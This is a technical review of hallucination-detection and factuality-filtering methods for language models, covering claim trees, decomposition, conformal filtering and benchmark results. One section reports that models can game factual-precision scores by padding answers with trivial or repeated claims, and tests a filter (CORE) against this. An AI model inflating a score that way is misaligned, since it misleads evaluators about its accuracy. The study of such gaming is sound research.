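The system always splits the root, which is an exception to the fourth step. But if the evidence for the root is already decisive, the system stops before checking any of the children. Otherwise it continues until the root's score settles, no claims remain, or it has processed 20 claims. A final veracity above 0.6 counts as true, one below 0.4 as false, and anything between as uncertain.

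Keeping reliability separate from veracity is useful because a veracity of 0.5 might come from ten good sources that disagree or from a search that found almost nothing. Further searching is more likely to help in the second case, but BTProp's single probability doesn't show which case applies.

The combining step suits hallucination detection less well. Before its developers trained a network for the purpose, Tree of Evidence took an average of the children's veracity, weighted by importance and reliability, and the network partly learned from those averages. Suppose one subclaim has a veracity of 0.9, a reliability of 0.8 and an importance of 0.7, and another has 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3. If the two weights are multiplied, the average is

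(0.56 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.2) / (0.56 + 0.27) = 0.67

The claim would count as true even though one part of it is probably false, because an average can hide a low value. That may be acceptable for a politician's statement that is broadly right.

The tests used statements made by people, mostly about politics and COVID-19. Each trial drew 50 claims from a set, so one claim is worth two percentage points. The figures are medians over ten trials. The table compares Tree of Evidence with the best of seven other methods in each column.

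| Model and method | LIAR (politics) | PolitiFact (politics) | Check-COVID | AdvFact (altered false claims) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Tree of Evidence | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, best alternative | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Tree of Evidence | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, best alternative | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

With the smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, the system scored lower than TELLER on two of the four sets. TELLER asks a model a fixed series of questions about a claim and combines the answers by logical rules. AdvFact contains only false claims, so its scores don't measure how often the system wrongly rejects a true one.

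The PolitiFact set comes from the fact-checking site of that name, which is one of the sources Tree of Evidence can search. *ToE* describes no step that blocks the site's own verdicts, so for some claims the system may have looked up the answer. In a small separate test, removing Wikipedia and the fact-checking sites cut accuracy from 80.0% to 56.6%. A sentence a language model has just written will rarely have a published fact-check, so fact-checking sites would be much less helpful for detecting hallucinations.

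### Separate evidence for each subclaim

All three systems look for evidence on individual subclaims. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* tests how much that matters. The study took 399 complex rumors posted on Twitter during breaking news and split them into 1,169 subclaims. Three annotators used news articles published within two days of the event to label each subclaim as true, false or unverified, and marked the sentences that justified the label.

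Qwen3-14B then classified each whole rumor as true or false. The researchers excluded rumors whose truth was never established. They tested the model with either the full set of articles repeated after every subclaim or only the sentences marked for that subclaim. They also tested it with the annotators' subclaim labels, with labels predicted by Qwen3-14B itself, and with no labels.

| What the model saw | Evidence repeated for each subclaim (macro-F1) | Own evidence for each subclaim (macro-F1) |
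|---|---|---|
| Subclaims with correct labels | 0.587 | 0.627 |
| Subclaims without labels | 0.581 | 0.549 |
| Subclaims with predicted labels | 0.434 | 0.596 |

Without splitting, the model scored 0.564. Only correct labels combined with separate evidence gave a statistically clear improvement over that. Separate evidence without labels did slightly worse than not splitting, perhaps because the model then had to judge every part and combine the results in one pass. The model scored worst when given its own doubtful labels alongside repeated copies of the same long block of text.

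Splitting also lowered scores on other subjects. With repeated evidence and no labels, it reduced macro-F1 from 0.755 to 0.688 on claims from a large collection covering many topics. On COVID-19 claims, macro-F1 fell from 0.737 to 0.725, a drop that could be due to chance.

The model reached only 0.627 even when every subclaim was correctly labeled. Much of the difficulty therefore came from having a language model combine the labels. A fixed rule would at least combine them consistently.

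The kind of mistake in the labels may also matter. Qwen3-14B caught 31% of the false subclaims, and only 28% of the subclaims it called false were false. A smaller network trained on the same task marked 35% of subclaims as unverified and caught just 4% of the false ones. With separate evidence, the network's labels led to a score of 0.584, close to the 0.596 from Qwen's. The researchers conclude that abstaining is safer than guessing wrong. However, the network's scores varied widely between runs, and a hallucination detector that misses 96% of false claims is safe only in that it rarely labels any claim false.

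*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* notes that splitting a claim can make searches more specific, but the rumor study could not benefit from this because it fixed the evidence in advance. If a system runs a new search for each subclaim, splitting helps produce separate evidence. The design to avoid is one that skips these searches and attaches the same documents to every subclaim.

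### Evidence spread across a text

Giving a claim its own short passage creates a different risk, since the passage may leave out something essential. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an answer is faithful to the documents supplied with the question. It addresses this risk by checking each claim twice, first against sections of those documents and then against all of them.

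Their example is an answer about a software free trial. The documents state in separate sentences that (1) only the free trial qualifies for an extension, (2) only new users with a verified identity are eligible, (3) the trial lasts 14 days, and (4) eligible users may request one seven-day extension. The answer claims that verified new users can get a one-time, seven-day extension of the free trial. This is correct, but confirming it requires sentences 1, 2 and 4. If the program reads two neighboring sentences at a time, no section contains all three, so the program returns "no evidence" for every section.

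In practice the sections are 25 sentences long and overlap by 10 sentences. The system first combines the section verdicts, with any contradiction outweighing support and any support outweighing a lack of evidence. A language model then reads the whole source and decides again. It receives a section as a hint about where to look only if that section seemed to support or contradict the claim. In the example, the model now finds support for the extension. It still finds none for the answer's claim that the trial includes priority email support, so the answer as a whole fails.

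The second check had mixed results:

| Test set | Check | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth++ (408 answers) | Sections only | 0.851 | 0.655 | 0.740 |
| RAGTruth++ (408 answers) | Sections, then full text | 0.845 | 0.718 | 0.776 |
| RAGTruth-Enhance (2,675 answers) | Sections only | 0.811 | 0.881 | 0.845 |
| RAGTruth-Enhance (2,675 answers) | Sections, then full text | 0.781 | 0.920 | 0.845 |

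With the second check, precision fell slightly on both sets and recall rose, so rereading mostly caught additional errors. It must often have rejected claims that had seemed well supported by a single section. The free-trial example suggests that rereading mainly rescues true claims, but that would have raised precision.

A much simpler check came fairly close to the full method on whole answers. GPT-4o mini, the model inside the system, scored an F1 of 0.727 on RAGTruth++ when asked to mark unsupported text in one pass. Splitting answers into claims mattered far more for locating the error. F1 for the overlap between the system's marked text and the annotators' was 0.404 with the full method and 0.081 with the single pass. Changing the model also made a bigger difference than adding the second check. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7 raised F1 for whole answers to 0.887 on RAGTruth++ but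 lowered it to 0.795 on the larger set, where GLM-4.7 produced more false alarms.

Yu and colleagues report that the system can miss changes in certainty. For example, a source might discuss whether a fraternity could sue a magazine, and an answer might present that tentative analysis as fact. The passage looks like support because the topic and names match. The system also raises false alarms when the documents repeat or contradict one another. Checking an answer with GPT-4o mini cost about one cent.

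### Fewer searches

Searching separately for every leaf repeats a lot of work. A long answer may contain dozens of claims about a few people or events, so the searches return many of the same pages. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to organize the whole process so that related claims share evidence. It doesn't build a tree beneath the claims, but a tree-based system could search the same way.

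The model splits an answer into claims and labels each one with its main subject and a confidence of high, medium or low. Claims with the same subject form a group. If every claim in a group has high confidence, the model judges them all without searching. Otherwise, it runs a search for the group, writes a one-sentence note on what it found, and uses the note to judge every claim in the group. It can reuse the note for later claims.

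Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 1,447 worked examples for training Qwen3-8B. Claude had the correct labels but had to reach them through real searches. The trained model averaged 3.14 searches per answer, while the earlier systems in the test averaged from 15.62 (VeriFastScore) to 106.90. Its macro-F1 was 73.4% on answers like those in its training data and 74.1% on a separate set labeled by people. The best earlier search systems scored 70.6% and 69.3%, respectively.

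Zheng and colleagues also removed parts of the method and repeated the test on the separate set.

| Version | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.10 | 74.05 |
| No reuse of notes | 5.72 | 72.41 |
| No grouping by subject | 6.35 | 71.82 |
| No use of confidence to decide when to search | 7.65 | 72.19 |

Every version that searched more was slightly less accurate. Extra searches return nearly relevant pages, which can mislead. For the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922, a search may return pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation a year later. Claims like this may explain why accuracy was lowest, at 67.3%, where the model had medium confidence. Accuracy was 85.1% for high-confidence claims and 80.4% for low-confidence claims, which often involved unusual names that are easy to search for.

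High-confidence verdicts were right 85.1% of the time, so about one in seven was wrong. Because the model skips the search when all its confidence scores are high, it can miss self-consistent errors, which documents are best placed to catch. Overall, the model still accepted 36% to 42% of the unsupported claims. Tree of Evidence avoids skipping the search entirely by searching at least once for the root, then choosing the next step based on the quality of the evidence, but it requires more searches.

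A system could keep most of the savings and reduce the risk by having a different model from the one that wrote the answer choose which groups to search, since two models seldom share the same consistent errors. It could also search for evidence on a small random sample of the high-confidence groups and use the errors found there to estimate how many it is missing elsewhere.

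## From single statements to a score for the whole answer

BTProp gives one probability for each sentence or short segment, but a reader usually wants to know whether to trust the whole answer. That could depend on how much of it is true, whether it says enough to be useful, or whether it contains any errors, and each of these needs a different score.

The score also depends on whether it counts sentences or claims. Suppose a four-sentence biography of Marie Curie makes ten claims, two of them false: that she moved to Paris in 1893 (it was 1891) and that she died in 1936 (it was 1934). The errors are in different sentences, so half of the sentences are false but only a fifth of the claims are. The average of BTProp's root probabilities estimates the share of true sentences. Estimating the share of true claims also requires the second pass down each tree.

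### Three scores for the same answer

The oldest of the three scores is the share of claims that the source supports, also called factual precision. Min and colleagues used it for FActScore in 2023. For the biography it is 8/10, or 0.8. The score ignores how much an answer says, so a model can raise it by saying less. This matters for *FactCorrector*, in which a model rewrites an answer until the share reaches a target or stops rising. The model can raise the share by deleting a doubtful claim instead of correcting it.

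F1 at K also rewards coverage. K is the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain, and S is the number the answer does contain. Recall is S/K, with a maximum of 1, and F1 at K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If K is 16, the biography's recall is 8/16 = 0.5, and

F1 at 16 = 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.62

This measure is recall only in a loose sense, because nobody lists the facts that the answer should include. Any 16 supported claims earn full recall, however unimportant they are. *FactReasoner* sets K to the median number of claims per answer in each dataset, for example 32 for biographies. The choice of K has a large effect on the score. In results that *HalluLens* cites from an older benchmark, LongFact, GPT-4 Turbo's F1 was 95.0 with K at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8, but its F1 with K at 64 was only 73.5,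 so its answers must often have contained fewer than 64 supported facts.

The third score is a flag that marks the whole answer as failed if any claim fails, so the biography fails. This suits dosage instructions, where one mistake can do harm, but it treats a wrong year the same as an invented career.

The table compares the biography with a version that keeps only four true claims and a version that adds ten trivial ones, such as "Marie Curie was a person".

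| Answer | Claims | Supported | Share supported | F1 at 16 | Any claim fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original biography | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.62 | Yes |
| Four true claims only | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.40 | No |
| Original plus ten trivial claims | 20 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.95 | Yes |

### Padding with easy claims

The padded biography is no more accurate than the original and is less pleasant to read, but its share and F1 are both higher. F1 rises more because the trivial claims also count as coverage. Only the flag still reflects the two errors, though it would pass an answer made up entirely of trivial claims.

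In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed that models can learn to exploit this. They trained Mistral 7B and the much weaker GPT-2 to write biographies that were full of obvious facts or repeated the same facts in different words. They scored the biographies with the FActScore method, with and without their CORE filter.

| Biographies | Share supported (%) | With CORE (%) |
|---|---|---|
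| Mistral 7B, normal | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Mistral 7B, uninformative | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Mistral 7B, repetitive | 78.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4 | 5.4 |

Without the filter, GPT-2 scored higher with platitudes than Mistral did with real biographies. GPT-2 gained much less from repetition, probably because a model needs at least one correct fact about a person to repeat.

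CORE filters the claims after the answer is split and before they are checked. It starts from a list of statements that are true of almost any subject, such as that the person exists, breathes or is famous. A model estimates how probable each claim is given those statements, and the claim's weight is the negative logarithm of that probability. A claim with a probability of 0.95 gets a weight of about 0.05, and one with a probability of 0.01 gets about 4.6. CORE then leaves out claims that the list already entails and, from the rest, selects the set with the greatest total weight in which no claim entails another. Only that set counts towards the score. In the padded biography, the ten trivial claims would drop out and the share would return to 0.8.

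In another test, Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the supported claims in good biographies and then added padding. With enough padding, the corrupted versions scored higher than the originals under FActScore, but they never did with CORE. These tests show that CORE resists padding, but human judges didn't rate any of the texts, so we don't know whether its scores match a reader's sense of accuracy. The filter also lowers the scores of normal answers. Mistral's fell from 83.4% to 71.3% on medical questions, so scores with and without CORE aren't comparable.

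### Judging claims and passages together

A second weakness of the share is that each verdict usually depends only on the passages retrieved for that claim. A passage about Curie's Nobel Prizes might also settle a claim about her career, but the program never compares the two. *FactReasoner* can use such a passage for both claims, because its weighted links join all the claims and passages of an answer in one probability model. Each claim starts with a probability of 0.5 and counts as supported only if it ends higher, so a claim with no relevant passage counts as unsupported.

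The developers tested three versions on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, whose facts people had labeled. In the table, F1 measures how well each method picked out the supported claims, and the last column shows the average gap between the estimated and true share of supported claims. Llama 3.1 70B made the judgments in every row.

| Method | F1 | Error in the share |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt, one claim at a time | 0.73 | 0.16 |
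| Each claim linked to its own passages | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| Each claim linked to every passage | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| Links between passages as well | 0.83 | 0.11 |

The whole gain came from letting claims share passages. When each claim used only its own passages, the probability model did no better than a simple prompt. Links between passages didn't help here because most of the passages agreed, though they could help where sources conflict. They also require many more comparisons. With 31 claims and three passages for each, the model needs 93 comparisons if claims use only their own passages and up to 2,883 if they share them. Linking the passages to each other adds up to 8,649 more.

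Extra links help only if they are labeled accurately. When a small NLI model labeled the links, linking every claim to every passage lowered F1 from 0.66 to 0.53.

The score depends on the source searched as well as the method. For the same answers to questions from the AskHistorians forum, the version that shares passages found support for 45% of the claims when it searched Wikipedia and 76% when it searched Google. The lower figure may be due more to gaps in Wikipedia than to errors in the answers, but nobody had labeled the answers, so it isn't clear which figure is closer to the truth.

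*FactReasoner* also proposes an answer-level score, the average of −P log P over the claims' probabilities, which should be lower for more truthful answers. It shouldn't replace the share, because it is 0 both when every claim is certainly true and when every claim is certainly false (the paper mistakenly gives infinity for the second case).

### When later claims rest on earlier ones

FactReasoner does not link claims directly to each other, which is a problem for answers that rely on step-by-step reasoning. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a set of school maths problems. Ada uses 12 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day and is adding a device that will use 2 more a day. At $1.50 per kilowatt-hour, how much will her weekly bill rise? The answer is 2 × 7 × $1.50 = $21.

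Llama 3.1 8B treated the 12 as an hourly figure and multiplied it by 24 hours and 7 days to get 2,016 for the week. The arithmetic is correct in its next step, 2,016 × $1.50 = $3,024, and in the final subtraction, $4,536 − $3,024 = $1,512. A checker that looked at those steps alone would pass them, but they are useless as statements about Ada's bill because they depend on the misread 12.

The links in this solution differ from those in a split sentence. The claim that Curie moved to Paris in 1893 is *part of* the sentence that she moved there in 1893 and studied physics. The wrong date makes the sentence false but doesn't affect the claim about physics. In Ada's solution, the bill *follows from* the consumption, so the error carries into every step that uses the figure. Those steps aren't necessarily false, since two mistakes can cancel out, but the solution no longer gives a reason to believe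 them. A step can also depend on several earlier ones, so the links form a graph instead of a tree.

The model writes BTProp's supportive premises after it has given its answer, so they aren't steps in that answer, although they resemble links of the second sort. The answer can be right even if the premises are wrong.

### Removing claims until the rest are safe

A score tells a reader how bad an answer is, but a program can also remove the doubtful parts. Conformal filtering does this with a statistical guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, developed it for answers whose claims can be judged separately. It works as follows:

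1. Collect answers from the model, split them into claims, and have people label each claim true or false.
2. Give every claim a confidence score by any method.
3. For each answer, find the lowest threshold at which all the claims that remain are true.
4. Sort these thresholds from lowest to highest. With n answers and an error rate of α, choose the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
5. In new answers, delete every claim that scores below the chosen threshold.

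Suppose one labeled answer has true claims scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and a false claim scored 0.6. Its safe threshold is just above 0.6. Filtering at that threshold removes the false claim but also the true claim scored 0.5.

With 99 labeled answers and an error rate of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the program uses the 90th lowest threshold. If a new answer comes from the same source as those 99, its safe threshold is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. In 90 of those places it is no higher than the chosen threshold, so there is a 90% probability that every remaining claim is true. When the position isn't a whole number, rounding up can raise the probability by at most 1/(n + 1), which is one percentage point with 99 answers.

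Under the guarantee, nine in ten filtered answers should contain no false claims, which is much stronger than nine in ten claims being true. The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but poor scores rank false claims above true ones, so the program has to delete more claims. BTProp's probabilities could serve as the scores, and the guarantee would still hold despite their miscalibration.

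Mohri and Hashimoto scored each claim mainly by how often it reappeared in five other GPT-4 answers to the same question. Fewer than a third of GPT-4's original biographies were free of errors. Filtering out low-scoring claims raised this share to about 80% and left around half of the claims. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, for example, filtering removed his date and place of birth and three award nominations but kept his career at *The Globe and Mail*.

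### What the guarantee assumes

The calculation depends on exchangeability, meaning that the new answer could trade places with any of the labeled ones without changing the probabilities. If users start asking about a new subject, or the company updates the model, the guarantee no longer applies to the old threshold. The labels must also be right, because the method can only guarantee that claims are true in the sense the annotators used.

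Even then, the 90% is an average over possible sets of labeled answers and over questions. An unlucky set of labeled answers can give a threshold that is too low. In the tests by Mohri and Hashimoto, which used 25 labeled answers at a time, the success rate varied between sets with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), the guarantee also may not hold evenly across topics or types of question. Suppose four-fifths of questions concern famous people and the rest concern obscure people. If 97% of the answers about famous people are free of errors but only 62% of those about obscure people are, the overall rate is still 90%. Later methods calibrate for groups of questions to reduce this problem.

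An empty answer also counts as a success, since it contains no false claims. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, filtered answers that Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini wrote for three question sets after up to three rounds of searching. With a target of 95%, between 95.8% and 97.2% of answers counted as successes, compared with 55.6% to 76.0% without filtering. But the filter kept only 4% to 31% of the claims, and between about half and nine-tenths of the answers were empty.

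The worst case was GPT-4o mini on a set of real search queries. The overall success rate was 96.4%, but 90.3% of the answers were empty, and only 71.7% of the non-empty answers were fully supported. Users who got an answer were therefore no safer than the typical user of an unfiltered system.

The confidence score and the small number of labeled answers probably made the losses worse. The score measured how closely a retrieved document resembled both the question and the claim, and a claim with the wrong date may resemble a document about the right person as closely as a claim with the correct date. The program also had only 30 labeled answers for setting each threshold. At 95%, the threshold's rank is 31 × 0.95 = 29.45, which rounds up to 30, so the program always used the strictest threshold in the set. A single false claim with a high score could then remove every claim from most of the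 other answers. More labeled answers would help with this, but better scores are needed too.

### Keeping a claim only with its support

Flat filtering can break an argument by removing a true step. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a problem about points on a straight line. One step of the solution calculates the slope, the next gives a second expression for it, and a third sets "these" equal. The flat filter removed the second step and kept the third, so a reader can't tell what "these" refers to.

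Their method requires each claim to follow from the question, accepted knowledge and the claims kept before it. GPT-4o draws a graph of which claims depend on which. At each possible threshold, the program first removes the claims whose risk scores are too high, then any claim that depends on a removed one, directly or through other claims. The threshold comes from labeled answers as before, except that a labeled answer now fails if any remaining claim is false or lacks support. A claim's risk score can also include the risk of the claims that follow from it, since a step that leads to doubtful conclusions is more doubtful.

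On competition maths problems, the method made 90% of answers free of false or unsupported steps while keeping about 80% of the claims. Applying the flat filter first and then deleting unsupported claims was less efficient. The threshold was set before the second deletion, so that deletion removed more claims than the target required.

The filtered solutions were also better starting points. GPT-4's original error rate was 28%. Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave it back its own solutions, filtered for an error rate of 5%, and asked it to fill the gaps. Its error rate fell to 10%, compared with 26% with flat filtering. When they filtered for an error rate of 10% instead, the difference was smaller, 10.9% compared with 16.6%.

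If people label the filtered answers directly, the minimum success rate doesn't depend on a good graph. To save work, annotators can instead judge each claim once, assuming that everything it depends on is true, but a link missing from the graph can then make an unsupported claim look acceptable. GPT-4o had trouble drawing graphs for long solutions, and its graphs for biographies were nonsensical and contained loops. Most facts in a biography don't follow from one another, so the flat filter works better there, although it can delete the claim that a man wrote novels and keep a remark about them.

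### Extensions in 2026

Strict targets still cause many correct steps to be deleted. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) attributes this to the scores, which measure how often a step reappears in other answers and are unreliable for steps that are correct but unusual. In one solution, all 12 steps were correct but relied on Vieta's formulas, which the model seldom used. Key steps never reappeared in other answers, so the original method deleted the whole solution.

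They trained a simple scoring model on up to 30 features of each claim, including its position, its links in the graph and its consistency with earlier steps. The filter makes yes-or-no decisions, which ordinary training can't adjust gradually, so they trained the scoring model on a smoothed version of the filter. They then used the trained model with the original filter, which preserves the guarantee. With the new scores, the filter kept 9 of the 12 steps.

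On 202 competition maths problems, the trained scores kept 60% to 105% more claims than the original scores at error rates of 5% to 8%, and the success rate met its target. The largest gain was 141%, at an error rate of 3%, but the success rate there fell just short of its target, and the filter still kept an average of only 1.76 claims out of 7.3, up from 0.73. On FELM, which has shorter chains of reasoning, the trained scores met the target at nine of ten error rates but kept more claims than the original scores at only six of those nine.

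Hittesdorf and colleagues warn that a scorer relying on position and links may fail on well-organized but wrong reasoning. Also, 81% of the maths solutions had no errors before filtering, so the filter had to fix only about half of the flawed ones to reach a 90% target.

Wang and colleagues act earlier, while the model is still writing. Their program estimates the risk of the whole solution after each step and stops before the risk passes a threshold set on labeled examples. A fixed penalty for each step is meant to keep the estimated risk from falling later. With a target error rate of 10%, the method came within a percentage point of the target on three datasets but kept only 25% to 35% of the claims. Stopping at a doubtful step also discards later steps that don't depend on it, which probably explains part of the loss.

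Wang and colleagues then tested whether the shortened reasoning led to better final answers. With Llama 3.1 8B on school maths problems, stopping early corrected 43% of wrong answers and spoiled 16% of right ones. Pruning finished solutions corrected 12% and spoiled 70%. They subtract the second rate from the first and report an average gain of 18.77% over three models and two datasets. But the two rates apply to different groups of answers, so the difference isn't a gain in accuracy. For a model that gets 80% of its answers right, correcting 43% of the other 20% adds 8.6 percentage points, while spoiling 16% of the 80% removes about 13. Stopping early is clearly better than pruning in this test, but a fairly accurate model could get more answers right without either method.

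## Testing a detector and counting its cost

A claim tree takes many requests to a language model, so it is worth building only if it finds false statements noticeably better than a method that needs fewer. Hou and colleagues tested BTProp on three collections of model-written text that people had labeled, using GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B as the checkers. Both models date from early 2024 and are now several generations old.

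### The three benchmarks

| Benchmark | Written by | Statements | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikibio-GPT3 | GPT-3 | 1,908 sentences | 73% |
| FELM-Science | ChatGPT | 683 segments | 15% |
| FactCheckGPT | ChatGPT | 661 claims | 24% |

The first set comes from *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023). It contains 238 articles that GPT-3 wrote in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people. Annotators judged 39.9% of the sentences entirely made up, 33.1% partly wrong and 27.0% accurate. The first two groups count as false.

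FELM-Science is one of five parts of the benchmark in *FELM* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023). It has 125 ChatGPT answers about science and technology, split into segments mostly at sentence boundaries, and 101 of the segments contain an error.

The FactCheckGPT paper, *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Reddy and colleagues, 2023), uses 94 ChatGPT answers chosen because they were likely to contain errors. Some were hallucinations that users had posted on Twitter. Most of the others were chosen because an automatic checker could support less than a fifth of their claims. Annotators split the answers into single-fact claims and found 159 of them false. They could not reach a verdict on another 30, even after searching by hand.

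AUC-PR depends on the share of false statements in a dataset. Random scores would get about 73 on Wikibio-GPT3 but only 15 on FELM-Science, so a result of 50 would be worse than chance on the first and well above chance on the second.

### SelfCheckGPT

BTProp's strongest competitor in most of these tests was SelfCheckGPT, the detector that Manakul and colleagues built. It relies on the idea that a model repeats what it knows and varies what it makes up. To check a biography of Marie Curie, it works as follows:

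1. Ask the model for 20 more biographies of Curie, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. For each sentence in the original and each new biography, ask a model whether the biography supports the sentence.
3. Count "no" as 1 and "yes" as 0, and average the 20 results.

If 13 of the 20 biographies don't support the sentence that Curie moved to Paris in 1893, its suspicion score is 13/20 = 0.65.

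BTProp's corrections also depend on sampling, but each sample answers a question about one fact. SelfCheckGPT compares a sentence with newly sampled biographies. If a biography doesn't mention when Curie moved, SelfCheckGPT treats a sentence about the move as less reliable, even if the sentence is true. Neither method can catch an error that the model repeats in every sample.

Manakul and colleagues also tried comparing the sentence with the samples in ways that need less computation. On their own set of biographies, asking a model gave an AUC-PR of 93.4, using an NLI model gave 92.5, and finding the word in the sentence that was rarest in the samples gave 85.6. They warned that asking a model is "quite computationally heavy" and suggested that the NLI version might be the most practical. Hou and colleagues compared BTProp with the version that asks a model.

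Their other baselines were the model's confidence in the statement alone, chain-of-thought prompting and maieutic prompting. The published version of the paper adds Focus, a detector based on word probabilities.

### What BTProp gained

The table gives the main results from the 2024 preprint.

| Benchmark | Checking model | AUROC: confidence alone | AUROC: SelfCheckGPT | AUROC: BTProp | AUC-PR: confidence alone | AUC-PR: SelfCheckGPT | AUC-PR: BTProp |
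|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikibio-GPT3 | GPT-3.5 | 73.1 | 82.6 | 80.7 | 85.7 | 91.3 | 90.4 |
| Wikibio-GPT3 | Llama 3 8B | 71.0 | 77.0 | 74.0 | 85.7 | 86.8 | 86.2 |
| FELM-Science | GPT-3.5 | 75.5 | 77.4 | 79.1 | 37.2 | 45.7 | 52.3 |
| FELM-Science | Llama 3 8B | 76.1 | 77.8 | 77.8 | 38.2 | 39.5 | 48.2 |
| FactCheckGPT | GPT-3.5 | 76.0 | 74.9 | 79.4 | 52.6 | 49.7 | 54.3 |
| FactCheckGPT | Llama 3 8B | 71.9 | 72.5 | 73.9 | 47.6 | 46.4 | 49.1 |

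Hou and colleagues summarize this as a gain of 3% to 9% over the best baselines, except on the biographies. The table only partly supports that. In the eight comparisons that exclude the biographies, BTProp's lead over the best baseline ranges from 0 to 8.7 points and reaches 3 points in only three. The relative improvements don't match the claim either, since they range from 0% to 22%. The 8.7-point lead is in AUC-PR on FELM-Science with Llama, and it shrinks to 4.7 points in the published version, where Focus is the best baseline.

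Some of the smaller leads could be due to chance. With 101 false segments and 582 true ones, the standard error of an AUROC near 79 is almost 3 points by a standard approximation. The difference between two detectors usually has a smaller error when both are tested on the same segments, because many of the segments are hard for both. But segments from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together, which makes the real uncertainty larger. A lead of 1.7 points on one such set is therefore weak evidence. The lead of 6.6 points in AUC-PR on the same segments is more encouraging, since AUC-PR gives more weight to the top of the list, where a reader would start checking.

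On biographies, SelfCheckGPT performed best with both models. The made-up careers in GPT-3's biographies probably differ a great deal from one sample to the next, and SelfCheckGPT is designed to detect such differences. A common misconception about physics is more likely to recur across samples.

Chain-of-thought prompting with GPT-3.5 had an AUROC of only 56.3 on FELM-Science because the model labeled most segments true. Maieutic prompting gives only yes-or-no verdicts, so it has no AUROC. Its F1 on FELM-Science was 27.2, while a program that flagged every segment would score about 26.

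In all of the tests above, the checking model read text by another model. When Llama 3 8B checked biographies it had written itself, BTProp beat plain confidence by 8.8 points of AUROC, compared with 3.0 points on GPT-3's biographies, partly because plain confidence scored lower on Llama's. The two sets of biographies were different, so the gains aren't strictly comparable. Still, the result is reassuring for people who want to use BTProp to have a model check its own answers.

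### How the design affects the numbers

**Thresholds.** F1 and accuracy require a threshold for flagging a statement. Hou and colleagues chose the one that gave each method its highest F1 on the test data, which nobody could do in practice without the labels. In the AUROC example, the false statements scored 0.9 and 0.4, and the true ones scored 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5, fixed in advance, flags one false statement and one true one, for an F1 of 0.5. Searching for the best threshold gives 0.4, which catches both false statements and raises F1 to 0.8.

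This search helps every method, so it doesn't obviously favor BTProp, but it makes all the F1 scores too high. The scores also need to be compared with a trivial baseline. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detectors, includes random scores, a program that flags everything, and one that always gives the more common verdict. On Wikibio-GPT3, flagging every sentence would give an F1 of about 84.4, compared with 84.5 for GPT-3.5's plain confidence and 87.6 for BTProp. On FELM-Science, accepting every segment would be 85.2% accurate, which is better than BTProp's 81.6% and SelfCheckGPT's 84.4%. Accepting everything catches no errors, so the detectors can still be useful, but accuracy is a poor measure there, as Hou and colleagues also say.

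AUROC and AUC-PR don't depend on a threshold, so the search leaves them unchanged.

Hou and colleagues removed sentences such as "Sure!" by hand, which can change the results noticeably. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.79 on 101 false and 582 true segments, and we put back 30 empty sentences labeled "true". Its AUROC rises to 0.80 if it scores them all as less suspicious than every false segment, and falls to 0.75 if it scores them all as more suspicious. Removing such sentences is fair to the methods as long as the choice doesn't depend on the methods' scores, but it could still change how the methods rank.

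BTProp skipped its splitting step on FactCheckGPT because people had already split the dataset's claims into atomic ones. The result therefore covers only premises and corrections, and leaves out any mistakes a model might make when it splits a sentence. This probably makes BTProp look better than it would on raw answers, since trees built only by splitting did worse than no tree in the strategy comparison. With GPT-3.5, BTProp's largest lead in AUROC was also on FactCheckGPT.

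BTProp reused the biography emission table for science and for Llama. A table fitted to each model and subject might have raised those scores. On Wikibio-GPT3, BTProp did worse than SelfCheckGPT even though only BTProp had labeled examples from the same collection.

### Counting the calls

Suppose BTProp splits the sentence "Marie Curie moved to Paris in 1893 and studied physics there" into two claims, corrects the one about the year, and writes three premises for the one about physics. The total below counts each request separately.

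| Step | Model calls |
|---|---|
| Resolve references, split the sentence and score it | 3 |
| Score each of the two claims | 2 |
| Choose a strategy for each claim | 2 |
| Write a question about the year | 1 |
| Sample five answers | 5 |
| Rewrite the claim to fit each answer | 5 |
| Write the premises | 1 |
| Score three premises | 3 |
| **Total** | **22** |

The eight corrections and premises also need 16 runs of the NLI model, which is small and needs little compute by comparison. A program could reduce the total by combining requests, for example by rewriting the claim for all five answers at once.

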